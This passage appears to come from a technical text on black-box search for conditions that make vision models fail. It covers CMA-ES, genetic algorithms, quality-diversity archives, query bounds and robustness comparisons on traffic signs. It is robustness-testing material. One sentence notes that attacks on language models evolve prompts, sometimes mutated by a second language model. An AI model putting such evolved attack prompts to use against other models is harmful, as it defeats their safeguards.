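In this example, fog density ranges from 0 to 0.02 per metre and the sun's height from 0° to 60°, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The search starts in the middle, at 0.010 and 30°, with a round cloud and $\sigma = 0.3$, the width Hansen suggests for a range of this length. One unit of $\mathbf{y}$ is then 0.006 in fog density and 18° in sun height. Suppose the first six samples are as follows.

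| Rank | Fog density | Sun height | Step $\mathbf{y}$ | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 3° | (1.0, −1.5) | 2.6 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 21° | (1.5, −0.5) | 1.9 | 0.285 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 12° | (0.5, −1.0) | 1.4 | 0.078 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 39° | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 48° | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 21° | (−1.0, −0.5) | 0.3 | 0 |

The weighted average step is $\bar{\mathbf{y}} = (1.10, -1.18)$, which moves the mean to a fog density of 0.0166 and a sun height of 9°. The path $\mathbf{a}$ is 1.19 times this step and has length 1.91. Under a random ranking the average length would be 1.25, so $\sigma$ grows by 18%, from 0.30 to 0.35. The shape becomes

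$$C = 0.787 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.155 \begin{pmatrix} 2.12 & -2.26 \\ -2.26 & 2.41 \end{pmatrix} + 0.058 \begin{pmatrix} 1.30 & -1.21 \\ -1.21 & 1.58 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.19 & -0.42 \\ -0.42 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The negative entries now give fog and sun height a correlation of −0.34, so a new sample with thicker fog than average will tend to have a lower sun. The round cloud has become a tilted ellipse, 43% longer along the direction of thicker fog and lower sun than across it.

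At this early stage, the tilt mostly reflects the direction in which the search is moving. Near a peak, the cloud gradually takes on the shape of the loss's contour lines. The learning rates are low because a tilt based on only six samples could be due to chance. If the loss did not depend on fog or sun, $C$ would on average stay the same.

The formula for $C$ measures steps from the old mean. In the example, the average squared length of the three selected steps along the diagonal is 2.65 from the old mean but 0.05 from the new one, because the three settings lie close together. The cross-entropy method, a relative of CMA-ES, measures from the new mean, so its cloud would collapse in the direction in which the loss is rising. Hansen warns that such methods are prone to stop too early.

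About a third of the next samples would also have fog above the limit of 0.02. The program can redraw these, but Hansen recommends that only when the best setting is not too close to the limit, and the worst fog is often the thickest allowed. Hansen also advises against moving each of these samples to the nearest allowed setting and using the moved samples in the updates. The updates assume normally distributed samples, so the step size may diverge or shrink too fast. It is safer to score the nearest allowed setting and subtract a penalty that grows with its distance from the original sample.

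### Why only the ranking matters

The update uses only the ranking of the losses in the table. If the first loss were 2,600 instead of 2.6, the new mean, step size and shape would be the same. A search that maximizes the negative log-probability of "pedestrian" therefore behaves like one that minimizes the probability. This may not hold when the score is an average over images, because the two averages can rank conditions differently. For example, if two images get probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 in fog, and 0.99 and 0.05 in low sun, the average loss is higher in low sun but the average probability is lower in fog.

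Jumps are harmless for the same reason. In the previous section's brightness example, a jump from 0.1 to 2.3 over a tiny change in brightness was 22 standard deviations for the Gaussian process, but CMA-ES only ranks one setting above the other. CMA-ES also stretches $C$ to adapt to badly scaled parameters, where a small change in one matters as much as a large change in another. According to Hansen, adapting $C$ can cut the number of evaluations by orders of magnitude when parameters are badly scaled or interact strongly.

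Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used this property in attacks that rely only on the classifier's label, not its probabilities. Their score is the size of the change to the image if the classifier is fooled, and a very large constant plus a large multiple of that size if it isn't. CMA-ES minimized this score even though it jumps at the classifier's decision boundary. In another version, people replaced the numerical score by picking the images that looked most like the original. The paper says that the order within the chosen group is irrelevant, but that is true only if all the chosen images have equal weight. With Hansen's default weights and six samples, the best sample counts eight times as much as the third best.

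Tied scores are a weakness, because ranking them provides no information. In a further experiment, Salamati and colleagues darkened the red, green and blue channels of traffic signs, and gave the same score to every image that the classifier still got right. Such a search has nothing to guide it until an image fools the classifier. Theirs used three generations of 240 images, so the first 240 amounted to random search. Hansen advises reformulating the objective when scores are flat. For the street scene, the loss is a better score than right or wrong, because it changes before the label does.

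Noise can also change the ranking when scores are averages over small samples of images, because two conditions with similar average losses may swap ranks from one sample to the next. Hansen notes that the step-size rule works poorly on very noisy functions.

### Queries, population size and restarts

CMA-ES needs more queries to learn the shape of its sampling distribution when there are more parameters. With two parameters and the default constants, it takes about 4 generations, or 25 queries, before 63% of $C$ comes from the search's own steps rather than the round starting distribution. With 17 parameters, it takes about 59 generations, or 700 queries. A search of 50 queries for one image can therefore learn how fog and sun should vary together if they are the only two parameters. With 17 parameters, the same search would end after four generations with a distribution that is still nearly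 round. It would still move the mean and adjust the step size, which may be enough to beat random search.

CMA-ES has negligible computing overhead. Hansen's formula for its computing time on a Pentium 4, a processor from the early 2000s, gives about 1.5 microseconds per query for 2 parameters and 15 microseconds for 17 parameters. Bayesian optimization takes far longer to choose each query. CMA-ES also allows a whole generation to be rendered and scored in parallel, although each generation has to wait for the one before.

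A single run usually ends on one peak, which may not be the highest. Larger populations are better at avoiding poor local maxima but converge more slowly, by at most a factor proportional to their size. Hansen's remedy is to stop a stalled run and restart it from a new point with a larger population. Signs of a stall include best scores that no longer change over many generations and a cloud of samples that has become extremely small.

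Restarts quickly increase the number of queries. If each run lasts 20 generations and the population doubles each time, three runs on two parameters use 120, 240 and 480 queries, or 840 in total. That is practical for an engineer testing one finished model. During training, the search would need 840 queries for every image and would have to repeat them as the model changed.

### A genetic algorithm on a list of transformations

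Normal distributions are little help when a setting is a list of operations. In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019), each setting is an ordered list of three or five image filters, such as "raise the contrast, strengthen the red channel, solarize". The ten kinds of filter, most with 20 or 30 strengths, give 211 options for each place in the list. Repeats are allowed, so there are about 9.4 million lists of three and 418 billion lists of five.

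The order of the filters matters. Solarizing, for example, inverts every pixel above a threshold. If the threshold is 128 and another filter brightens by half, a pixel of value 100 that is brightened first becomes 150, which solarizing turns into 105. Solarizing first leaves the pixel at 100, and brightening then makes it 150.

The fitness $f$ of a list is the classifier's accuracy on a set of images after that list is applied to every image, and the search looks for the list with the lowest $f$. The algorithm starts with $P$ random lists and repeats three operations.

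The genetic algorithm chooses parents at random, with probability proportional to $1/f$, where $f$ is the accuracy under a given list of filters. If three lists reduce accuracy to 20%, 40% and 80%, their probabilities of being chosen are 57%, 29% and 14%. Weaker lists can still be chosen because they may contain a useful filter.

Crossover cuts two parents at the same random position and swaps the tails. If the parents are (brightness, solarize, greyscale) and (red, contrast, sharpness) and the cut comes after the first filter, the children are (brightness, contrast, sharpness) and (red, solarize, greyscale). Crossover helps when neighbouring filters do damage together, because a child often inherits the pair intact.

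Mutation replaces each filter, with probability 0.1, by a random draw from the 211 options, so about 73% of three-filter lists stay unchanged. Mutation can add filters that no current parent has.

The children replace the parents, and the program separately stores the most damaging list found so far. A run of $K$ generations takes $P(K+1)$ fitness evaluations.

Selection here uses the values of the scores, so this algorithm, unlike CMA-ES, is sensitive to their scale. At the start, when most lists reduce accuracy only slightly, a list that leaves 99% accuracy is nearly as likely to be selected as one that leaves 90%. Near the end, a list that leaves 1% is twenty times as likely to be selected as one that leaves 20%, and at 0% the formula is undefined. Selecting by rank avoids both problems.

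Volpi and Murino tried the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy. The genetic algorithm used a population of ten lists and ran for 99 generations, a total of 1,000 fitness evaluations. It found lists of three filters that cut accuracy to 12.2%, averaged over six trained networks. Random search with ten times as many evaluations cut it to 16.0%. The genetic algorithm needed about 310 evaluations to find lists in the most damaging 0.1%, whereas random search needs 1,000 draws on average. Each evaluation used 1,000 images, so the genetic algorithm's full run took a million queries.

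An accuracy of 12% on ten digits is close to guessing, and filters that erased the digits would produce the same figure. The filters probably left the digits recognizable, because networks that Volpi and Murino later trained against such lists kept about 98% accuracy under a fresh search. The experiment doesn't test selection, crossover and mutation separately, so it is unclear how much crossover adds to the other two.

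### Which method suits which parameters

A genetic algorithm is the natural choice for ordered lists, and for options with no meaningful distance between them, such as rain, snow or hail. CMA-ES needs numbers, and numbering the kinds of weather implies distances that don't exist, which is also a problem for a Gaussian process. The program also has to round each sample to one of the options. Once the samples are close together, nearly all of them round to the same option, and the search can no longer switch to another. With three kinds of weather, the engineer can run CMA-ES once for each, but this is impractical with thousands of combinations.

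CMA-ES has the advantage over a genetic algorithm when continuous parameters act together. Suppose a sun at 40° is harmful only in thick fog, where it lights up the whole scene, and a sun at 5° only in thin fog, where its glare reaches the camera. Two harmful parents, written as (fog density, sun elevation), might be (0.018, 40°) and (0.006, 5°). Crossover produces (0.018, 5°) and (0.006, 40°), which may both be harmless. CMA-ES can align its sampling distribution with the line between the two harmful points and keep sampling there.

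Volpi and Murino's mutation is also poor at fine adjustment. It draws from all 211 options, so a given filter has about a one in a thousand chance per generation of moving to a neighbouring strength. Genetic algorithms for continuous parameters usually add small random changes instead, but the user must choose the size of those changes, whereas CMA-ES adapts that size automatically.

Salamati and colleagues compared CMA-ES with a genetic algorithm on handwritten digits, using 720 queries each. Both methods made the first of the two networks misclassify every image. CMA-ES changed the images by an average of 0.9% to 6.6% of the brightness range, depending on the digit, while the genetic algorithm changed them by 13% to 19%. This result supports using CMA-ES for continuous parameters, but it is weak evidence that learning how the parameters vary together helps. The search covered 784 pixels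 with four samples per generation instead of the default 23, and 180 generations are far too few to learn how that many pixels vary together. The advantage of CMA-ES probably came more from its step-size control.

Current variants mostly change how a setting is encoded or what the search can observe. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys them. It describes GenAttack as a genetic algorithm that evolves changes to an image, adapts its mutation and always keeps the best candidates. It describes EvoIBA as a version of CMA-ES that has a diagonal covariance matrix and uses only the top label. A diagonal matrix can scale the search along each parameter separately but cannot represent correlations between parameters. This is a reasonable limitation for pixels, since a full matrix for a 224 by 224 colour image would have 11 billion distinct entries.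 A full matrix for three weather parameters has only six, so there is no reason to leave out the correlations.

The One Pixel Attack uses differential evolution, which makes a new candidate by adding the difference between two members of the population to a third. Other methods rank candidates on several goals at once, such as damage and stealth. Memetic methods improve individual candidates with local search, including gradient steps. In attacks on language models, the candidates are prompts, and a second language model sometimes mutates them. Most of the image attacks in the survey change pixels, but IGAff evolves geometric transformations of the image and adds the results to the training data.

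Dong and colleagues point out that attack papers often change the encoding, the score, the feedback and the query budget together, which makes it hard to tell what the evolutionary algorithm itself contributes. They call for controlled comparisons with other black-box methods.

### One worst setting or many bad ones

A test report may need only the worst setting found. CMA-ES can return either its most harmful sample or the mean of its final sampling distribution. Hansen expects the mean to be better than the best sample of the last generation, and checking it takes one more query. The mean has a further advantage when scores are noisy, because the top sample may rank first by luck.

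Training may work better with a distribution of bad settings, from which the program can draw a different one for each image. CMA-ES searches with a distribution, but its final distribution describes the bad conditions poorly. As the search approaches a peak, the distribution shrinks towards a single point, however wide the surrounding region of high loss is.

Simply asking for the distribution $q$ with the highest average loss doesn't help, since no average can exceed the maximum, and the answer is again the single worst setting. The objective has to reward spread:

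$$\max_{q} \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim q}\left[L(\theta, R(x,p), y)\right] + \tau H(q)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out $q$ is, and $\tau$ sets how much spread is worth. The exact solution gives each setting a probability proportional to $e^{L/\tau}$. If there are only two conditions, with losses of 2.0 and 1.8, then $\tau = 0.5$ gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, while $\tau = 0.05$ gives 98% and 2%.

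A point search and a distribution search can return different conditions. Suppose the loss reaches 3 at one exact sun angle and falls off within a tenth of a degree, while a broad range of fog settings gives 2.5. A point search that finds the spike returns that sun angle. A distribution search with a moderate $\tau$ puts nearly all its weight on the fog, which a camera is far more likely to encounter. A training program may also carry a distribution or a population over from one epoch to the next.

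The normal distribution in CMA-ES has only one peak, so it can't cover both thick fog at noon and clear air at sunset without also covering the harmless weather in between. A genetic algorithm's population could include both, but selection tends to fill it with descendants of whichever condition is worse.

Quality-diversity search prevents this by comparing each setting only with similar ones. The engineer divides the conditions into cells, say five bands of fog density by five bands of sun height, and the search keeps an archive of the most harmful setting found in each of the 25. A new setting enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it is more harmful than the one already there. The search creates new settings by varying those from anywhere in the archive, so it continues to explore moderate fog after finding something worse at sunset. Other parameters, such as camera height, can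 still vary within each cell.

Dong and colleagues list three usual measures of such an archive: its best score, its coverage (the share of cells filled) and a combined "QD score", which is normally the sum of the scores over all filled cells. If the cells are defined by fog and sun, a harmless setting fills a cell as well as a harmful one, so full coverage doesn't mean 25 failures. Coverage counts failures only if the cells represent kinds of failure, such as "pedestrian missed" or "pedestrian taken for a post", and the archive admits only failures. When scores are noisy, a setting with one lucky score can hold its cell against more harmful ones. The search also has to divide its queries among all the cells, so on a small budget it will usually find a less harmful worst case than a search that aims only for the maximum.

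## What theory predicts about the number of queries

The number of queries a search needs depends first on what fraction of the allowed range is harmful. For random search, it depends only on that fraction, whatever the shape of the loss. The guarantees for other methods require further assumptions about the loss, which rendered images often violate.

### Random draws

Suppose the model fails in a fraction $r$ of the allowed range. One draw misses that region with probability $1-r$, and $k$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-r)^k$. To find a failure with confidence $1-\delta$, the engineer needs this probability to be at most $\delta$, which gives

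$$k \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-r)}$$

For $r = 0.01$ and 95% confidence, $k$ is 299. When $r$ is small, the formula comes to about $3/r$. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) gives the same condition in another form: after 299 draws, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the range is worse than the worst setting found. This requires no smoothness, but it doesn't limit how bad the remaining 1% can be. If glare makes the model fail only in a 0.1° band within a 60° range of sun angles, random search needs about 1,800 draws to have a 95% chance of finding it.

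The number of parameters matters only through $r$. A failure region that spans 20% of each parameter's range fills $0.2^d$ of the whole.

| Parameters | Share of the range | Random draws for 95% confidence | Grid that cannot miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 74 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 373 | 125 |
| 7 | 0.00128% | about 234,000 | 78,125 |

A grid with five values per parameter needs a third as many queries as random search, but it is reliable only if the failure region is a box aligned with the parameters and the engineer knows its width. Suppose failure depends only on sun angle and occurs in a band covering 2% of the angles. Random search then needs 149 draws, however many other parameters vary. The grid of 125 settings includes only five sun angles, so it has about a 10% chance of hitting the band.

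The share $r$ also depends on which scale the program samples uniformly. Suppose visibility ranges from 150 to 1,000 metres, as before, and the model fails below 200 metres. Uniform draws of fog density hit the failure region 29% of the time, so nine draws are enough for 95% confidence of finding at least one failure. Uniform draws of visibility hit it 6% of the time, so the engineer needs 50.

Searching each image separately requires more draws. If 1% of the range is harmful for each of 5,000 images, 299 draws per image will miss the failure on about 250 of them, so the test will overstate robust accuracy by five percentage points. Finding a failure on every image with 95% confidence takes about 1,140 draws per image. Engstrom and colleagues used ten draws in training. If all ten are harmless, the engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure regions larger than 26% of the range.

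### Covering the range

Random search learns nothing about a setting from its neighbours. Suppose instead that the loss cannot change too fast, so that for some constant $\Lambda$ and any two settings

$$|f(p) - f(p')| \le \Lambda \, \lVert p - p' \rVert$$

A loss is Lipschitz if moving a distance $r$ in the search range changes it by at most $\Lambda r$. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, uses this assumption to bound the number of queries. A search can get within $\varepsilon$ of the highest loss by covering the range with balls of radius $\varepsilon/\Lambda$ and scoring the centre of each. The worst setting lies in one of the balls, and the centre of that ball scores at most $\varepsilon$ lower. The number of balls, and therefore of queries, grows as $(\Lambda/\varepsilon)^d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters searched.

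For example, if each parameter is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and distance is the largest difference in any one parameter, the balls are cubes. If $\Lambda = 5$ and the engineer will accept an error of 0.25 in the loss, each cube has sides of 0.1. Covering the range then takes 100 queries for two parameters, 1,000 for three and ten million for seven.

No method can guarantee the same accuracy with appreciably fewer queries. If every query so far has returned a loss of zero and the balls around those queries don't cover the range, some setting lies more than $\varepsilon/\Lambda$ from all of them, and a peak higher than $\varepsilon$ fits there without breaking the limit on slope. Benning shows that the lower bound from this argument matches the covering bound to within one evaluation. Plain grid search is therefore optimal in the worst case, where using past scores to choose the next query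 doesn't help.

*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) applies the same covering idea to random search. In the three-parameter example, random search needs 2,995 draws to have a 95% chance of landing within 0.05 of the worst setting in every parameter, provided that setting is away from the limits. If it is in a corner of the range, only an eighth of the surrounding cube lies within the range, and the number of draws rises to about 24,000. This matters for weather because the worst fog is often the thickest allowed.

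If the slope of the loss also changes at a limited rate, the exponent in Benning's bound falls from $d$ to $d/2$, whether or not the search can use gradients. Gradients don't help in the worst case because the loss is flat everywhere except at one hidden peak, so the gradient is zero at every setting queried. A real vision model's loss usually slopes somewhere, so an adaptive method can do better than the bound suggests, though the bound doesn't show how much better.

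### Bounds for Gaussian-process search

Gaussian-process search assumes more than a limit on slope. Srinivas and colleagues measure its performance by regret, the total amount by which $T$ queries fall short of the highest loss:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( f(p^*) - f(p_t) \right)$$

The best of the queries falls short by at most the average, $R_T/T$. For a finite set of $N$ settings, a loss drawn from the Gaussian process itself, and scores with noise of variance $s^2$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

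$$R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{8}{\ln(1+s^{-2})}\; T\, \beta_T\, \gamma_T}, \qquad \beta_T = 2\ln\frac{N T^2 \pi^2}{6\delta}$$

Here $\sqrt{\beta_T}$ is the factor $\kappa$ in the upper confidence bound, and $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ noisy scores can give about the loss. For the squared-exponential kernel in the worked brightness example, $\gamma_T$ grows only as $(\log T)^{d+1}$, so the average regret falls to zero roughly as $\sqrt{(\log T)^{d+1}/T}$. The number of parameters now appears in the exponent of a logarithm instead of the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$, which is much better for large $T$.

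At realistic budgets the guarantee is too loose to be useful. Suppose a search has 50 queries, 1,000 possible settings, a prior standard deviation of 1 for the loss, the noise variance of 0.09 used earlier and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails. Querying a single setting 50 times would give an information gain of 3.2, so $\gamma_{50}$ is at least that. The theorem's upper bound on the shortfall is therefore at least 2.7, though actual searches may do far better.

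Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, ask how well any method could do. They place a single bump of height $2\varepsilon$ somewhere on a grid, so that finding a good setting means identifying which cell holds the bump. Noise forces the search to spend about $s^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries to tell a bump from nothing. A limit $B$ on the roughness of the loss determines how narrow the bump can be, and so how many cells there are. The result is that any method needs at least on the order of

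$$\frac{s^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/2} \;\text{(squared exponential)}, \qquad \frac{s^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/\nu} \;\text{(Matérn)}$$

queries, where a larger $\nu$ means a smoother loss. Under the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 2.5$, halving the error takes about nine times as many queries with three parameters and 28 times as many with seven.

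For the squared-exponential kernel, the upper bound from Srinivas and colleagues' method has a logarithm to the power $2d$, while the lower bound has $d/2$. Scarlett and colleagues call the bounds nearly matching, but at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ with three parameters, the two powers differ by a factor of about a thousand, ignoring constants.

Other algorithms have since closed the gap, apart from logarithmic factors that don't depend on the number of parameters. According to Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*, these algorithms mostly ignore past scores when choosing queries. One queries wherever the model is most uncertain. Takeno and colleagues consider such rules of limited practical use, and prove similar bounds for a version that uses the scores. It makes two copies of each score, one by adding artificial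 noise and the other by subtracting the same noise. It uses one copy to guide the search and the other to choose which setting to report. They also note that the original rule is already known to be near-optimal when scores have no noise, as when a deterministic renderer produces a single scene.

The best worst-case guarantees for both Lipschitz losses and Gaussian processes have been proved for methods that spread out their queries without using the scores. This is a reason not to use these theorems to predict how many fewer queries Bayesian optimization needs than random search.

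### When the loss jumps

Strictly speaking, most rendered images break the smoothness assumption. With 256 brightness levels per channel, only finitely many images are possible, so the loss has finitely many values and changes between them in steps. Such a function has no constant $\Lambda$ and no roughness limit $B$. Scarlett and colleagues compute roughness as $\int |F(\xi)|^2 / K(\xi)\, d\xi$, where $F$ and $K$ are the Fourier transforms of the loss and the kernel. For a step, $|F|^2$ falls off only as $1/\xi^2$, more slowly than $K$ does, so the integral is infinite.

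Whether this matters in practice depends on the size of the steps. If the loss is a Lipschitz function plus a remainder that never exceeds $j$ in size, the covering argument still holds, but the best grid setting is now guaranteed only to be within $\varepsilon + 2j$ of the maximum. If the remainder comes from single pixels flipping at a pedestrian's outline and stays below 0.01, the guarantee weakens by less than 0.02 and the engineer can treat the loss as smooth.

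Some engines can cause large jumps in the loss by swapping a car's detailed model for a simpler one at a set distance, which changes many pixels at once. In the earlier example where the loss jumps from 0.1 to 2.3, $j$ is at least 1.1, so the guarantee is useless. The engineer could instead treat the jump as a steep slope spread over a brightness change of 0.02. $\Lambda$ is then about 88 on the rescaled range, and a grid for three equally steep parameters needs about 5.5 million settings. The formula for random search doesn't change, because it depends on how much of the range is harmful, not on how abruptly the harm begins.

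The bounds can guarantee nearly as little for a loss without jumps. If many gaps separate its harmful settings, as Engstrom and colleagues found for rotation angles, the loss has a large $\Lambda$ and a short length scale, so the bounds are weak.

### What is proved for CMA-ES

CMA-ES is exactly invariant to any change in the loss scale that preserves the ranking, which follows directly from the algorithm. Convergence has been much harder to prove. *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES* (2024) treats the stability of the algorithm's internal state as a step toward a proof. A full proof for CMA-ES now exists, but only for ellipsoidal functions, which have a single peak and ellipses as contour lines.

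*Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (Gissler, 2026) extends the theory to functions with many peaks, for a simpler method that adapts the step size but not the covariance matrix. Restated for maximization, the theorem is that if the search starts close enough to a peak with a small enough step size, and the function is smooth and properly curved near that peak, then with high probability the distance to the peak shrinks by a roughly constant factor per generation. The probability can't reach one because a normal distribution can always sample a point far away. The proof requires cautious algorithm settings, though Gissler expects the result to hold for the defaults.

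The theorem also applies to peaks that are not the highest. In Gissler's experiments on a standard test function with ten parameters, runs that started beside an inferior optimum converged to it as steadily as others converged to the best one. Once the step size has shrunk to 5% of the range, a peak half the range away is ten standard deviations away, and no practical number of samples will reach it. With rendered images, even the local theorem eventually fails, because samples drawn close enough together produce identical images and tied scores.

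Restarting CMA-ES amounts to random search over starting points, so the same formula gives the number of runs needed. Suppose that a fifth of starting points lead to the highest peak and that each run reaches its peak in 120 queries. Reaching the highest peak with 95% confidence then takes 14 runs, or 1,680 queries. For the same confidence, random search needs only 299 queries if the harmful region around that peak fills 1% of the range, but 2,995 if it fills 0.1%. CMA-ES therefore has the advantage when a small harmful region sits at the top of a broad slope, though no theorem can establish whether a particular model's loss has that shape.

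### The price of a gradient

Where a gradient exists, computing it takes surprisingly little computation. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) explain why in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation runs the program once and stores every intermediate value, then works backwards from the result, visiting each step once and doing a fixed amount of work there. Computing all the derivatives therefore takes a constant multiple of the work of one evaluation, however many parameters there are. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the multiple at about 4 to 5 in many cases. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) extends the bound to programs with kinks, which include most neural networks. The main drawback is memory use, because the program must keep all the intermediate values.

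Finite differences need $d + 1$ evaluations to estimate a gradient over $d$ parameters if the engineer moves each parameter in one direction only. For an attack on 268,203 pixel values, that means 268,204 evaluations, whereas computing the gradient directly takes the equivalent of about five. For three parameters, such as fog, sun and camera height, finite differences need only four, so an engineer needs few or no extra queries when the renderer has no gradient. The main difficulties are discontinuities and choosing how far to move each parameter.

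Reverse mode also needs access to the program's individual operations, so it cannot work when the function value comes from an outside simulation package, as Gasnikov and colleagues point out. A gradient that takes little computation can still be wrong, as in the example of the half-hidden lamp.

Even a correct gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of one setting. It shows which way is up from there, and two losses that agree near that setting can differ completely elsewhere. Standard theory gets fast global convergence from gradients by assuming that the gradient is large wherever the loss is far from its best value. One common version, turned round for maximization, is

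$$\mu\left(f(p^*) - f(p)\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla f(p) \rVert^2$$

for some $\mu > 0$. With a limit on how fast the gradient changes, each step then removes a fixed share of the remaining shortfall. But as Benning notes, the assumption rules out any flat point other than a global optimum. The many low peaks that Engstrom and colleagues found violate it.

### Danskin's theorem and inexact maxima

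Adversarial training also needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the model's weights. The worst setting shifts when the weights change, but Danskin's theorem means the program does not have to differentiate through the search. If only one setting $p^*$ maximizes the loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the loss with $p^*$ held fixed.

To see why, let the loss be $\theta p - p^2/2$, with one weight $\theta$ and one parameter $p$. The worst setting is $p = \theta$, so the worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2$ and its slope in $\theta$ is $\theta$. Differentiating the original loss with respect to $\theta$, with $p$ held fixed at the worst setting, gives $p$, which is also $\theta$. The worst setting moves as $\theta$ changes, but this doesn't affect the slope because the loss is flat in $p$ at its peak.

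Stopping the search early can cause a larger error in the training update than in the loss. At $\theta = 1$, the worst setting is $p = 1$, with a loss of 0.50. A search that stops at $p = 0.8$ finds a loss of 0.48, only 4% too low, but the slope it passes to training is 0.8 instead of 1, which is 20% too low. If the search stops on a different peak, the update may have little to do with the worst case. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that substantially suboptimal searches can mislead training, and observes that in practice people stop the search early anyway.

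Ties for the highest loss cause trouble even when the search is exact. Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that a step against the gradient at any one maximizer lowers the worst-case loss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a result by Latorre and colleagues that such a step can raise it when there are several maximizers. Suppose fog and low sun both give a loss of 2.0, and the gradients for two of the weights are $(2, 1)$ in fog and $(-1, 1)$ in low sun. A step of $-0.1$ times the fog gradient lowers the fog loss to about 1.5 but raises the low-sun loss, and therefore the worst-case loss, to about 2.1.

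Mixing the two gradients avoids this. One third of the fog gradient plus two thirds of the low-sun gradient is $(0, 1)$, and a downhill step of 0.1 times that vector lowers both losses to 1.9. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a form of the theorem that assumes the loss is convex in the weights. In that form, all such weighted averages are generalized gradients of the worst-case loss. This supports training on several bad conditions at once when they are about equally bad.

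Training against an imperfect search still has some justification. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but finds that the method works well in practice against the kind of perturbation used in training. Mądry and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If the search finds only a local maximum, the theorem still applies to a smaller range where that maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss on the condition found, but not necessarily on worse conditions elsewhere.

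The theory is clearer for random search. The most harmful of $k$ draws is an exact maximum over those draws, so the update correctly lowers the worst-of-$k$ loss, which is a milder objective than the true worst case. The draws also change every epoch. If 1% of the range is harmful for an image, ten random draws per epoch will hit that region in 9.6% of epochs, or about ten times in 100 epochs, compared with about once for a single draw per epoch. Random search therefore occasionally trains the model on its rare failures, whereas PGD that always starts from the same setting can reach the same poor local maximum every epoch and never find them.

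## Comparisons of search methods on a fixed budget

Experiments can measure how many queries CMA-ES or Bayesian optimization saves on a given vision model, provided that every method searches the same range with the same number of queries. No theorem predicts this saving. Four comparisons from 2017 and 2018, one from 2023 and one from 2026 come close to meeting that condition. The older comparisons attack models that newer models have since replaced, so their success rates are out of date. Their rankings of search methods may still hold, but only if the losses of newer models have a similar shape.

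### Traffic signs under a moving camera and light

The 2023 experiment by Venkatesh and colleagues is the closest of these to a search over lighting and viewpoint. They rendered 56 kinds of traffic sign with PyTorch3D, a differentiable renderer, and trained a small classifier that got 95% of the unaltered images right. Their smaller search varies seven parameters: the camera's azimuth, elevation, tilt and distance, and the light's azimuth, elevation and distance. Each can change by up to 20% of its full range in either direction, so the camera can move up to 24° to each side and the light up to 10°.

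With 225 evaluations per image, random search reduced robust accuracy to 60%, CMA-ES to 53%, and PGD from many random starts to 51%. The strongest attack at this budget was ASD, which alternates CMA-ES sampling with PGD descent and reduced accuracy to 46%. A grid with four values per parameter, or 16,384 settings, lowered it to 35%. A coarser grid with PGD from every point lowered it to 27% with about 15,300 evaluations. The 46% from ASD therefore overstates robust accuracy by at least 19 percentage points.

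A rough interpolation converts these accuracies into query counts. Going from 225 random draws to 16,384 grid settings lowers robust accuracy by 25 points, or about four points per doubling. At that rate, random search would need about 750 draws to match CMA-ES, 1,050 to match PGD from random starts and 2,500 to match ASD. CMA-ES would save about two thirds of the queries. The estimate assumes accuracy falls steadily with each doubling and a grid lowers it as much as the same number of random draws. If 16,384 random draws would lower it more than the grid does, the savings are smaller.

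The larger search adds the colour of the light and the shininess of the sign, bringing the nominal number of parameters to 17. The ranges in the supplement show that only 15 vary, because Venkatesh and colleagues fix the light's distance and give the brightness of its diffuse component the same minimum and maximum. At 225 evaluations, random search reached 38%, CMA-ES 32%, PGD from random starts 23% and ASD 20%. All four attacks are stronger here because the extra parameters give the classifier more ways to fail. A grid is infeasible with this many parameters, so there is no comparable check on how far 20% is from the true worst case.

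Gradients also help more in the larger search. Adding PGD to random search gains 9 points with 7 parameters and 15 points with 17 parameters. CMA-ES gains 7 points over random search in the smaller search and 6 points in the larger one. It ran for only 25 generations, and it needs about 60 to learn the shape of a distribution over 17 parameters.

The smaller differences may not be reliable. Venkatesh and colleagues set aside one scene configuration per sign for testing. If that means 56 test images, the seven-point gap between random search and CMA-ES amounts to four images, and each accuracy has a standard error of about six points. The test set may be larger, since 60% of 56 is not a whole number. CMA-ES beats random search in both settings, so its lead is less likely to be due to chance, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

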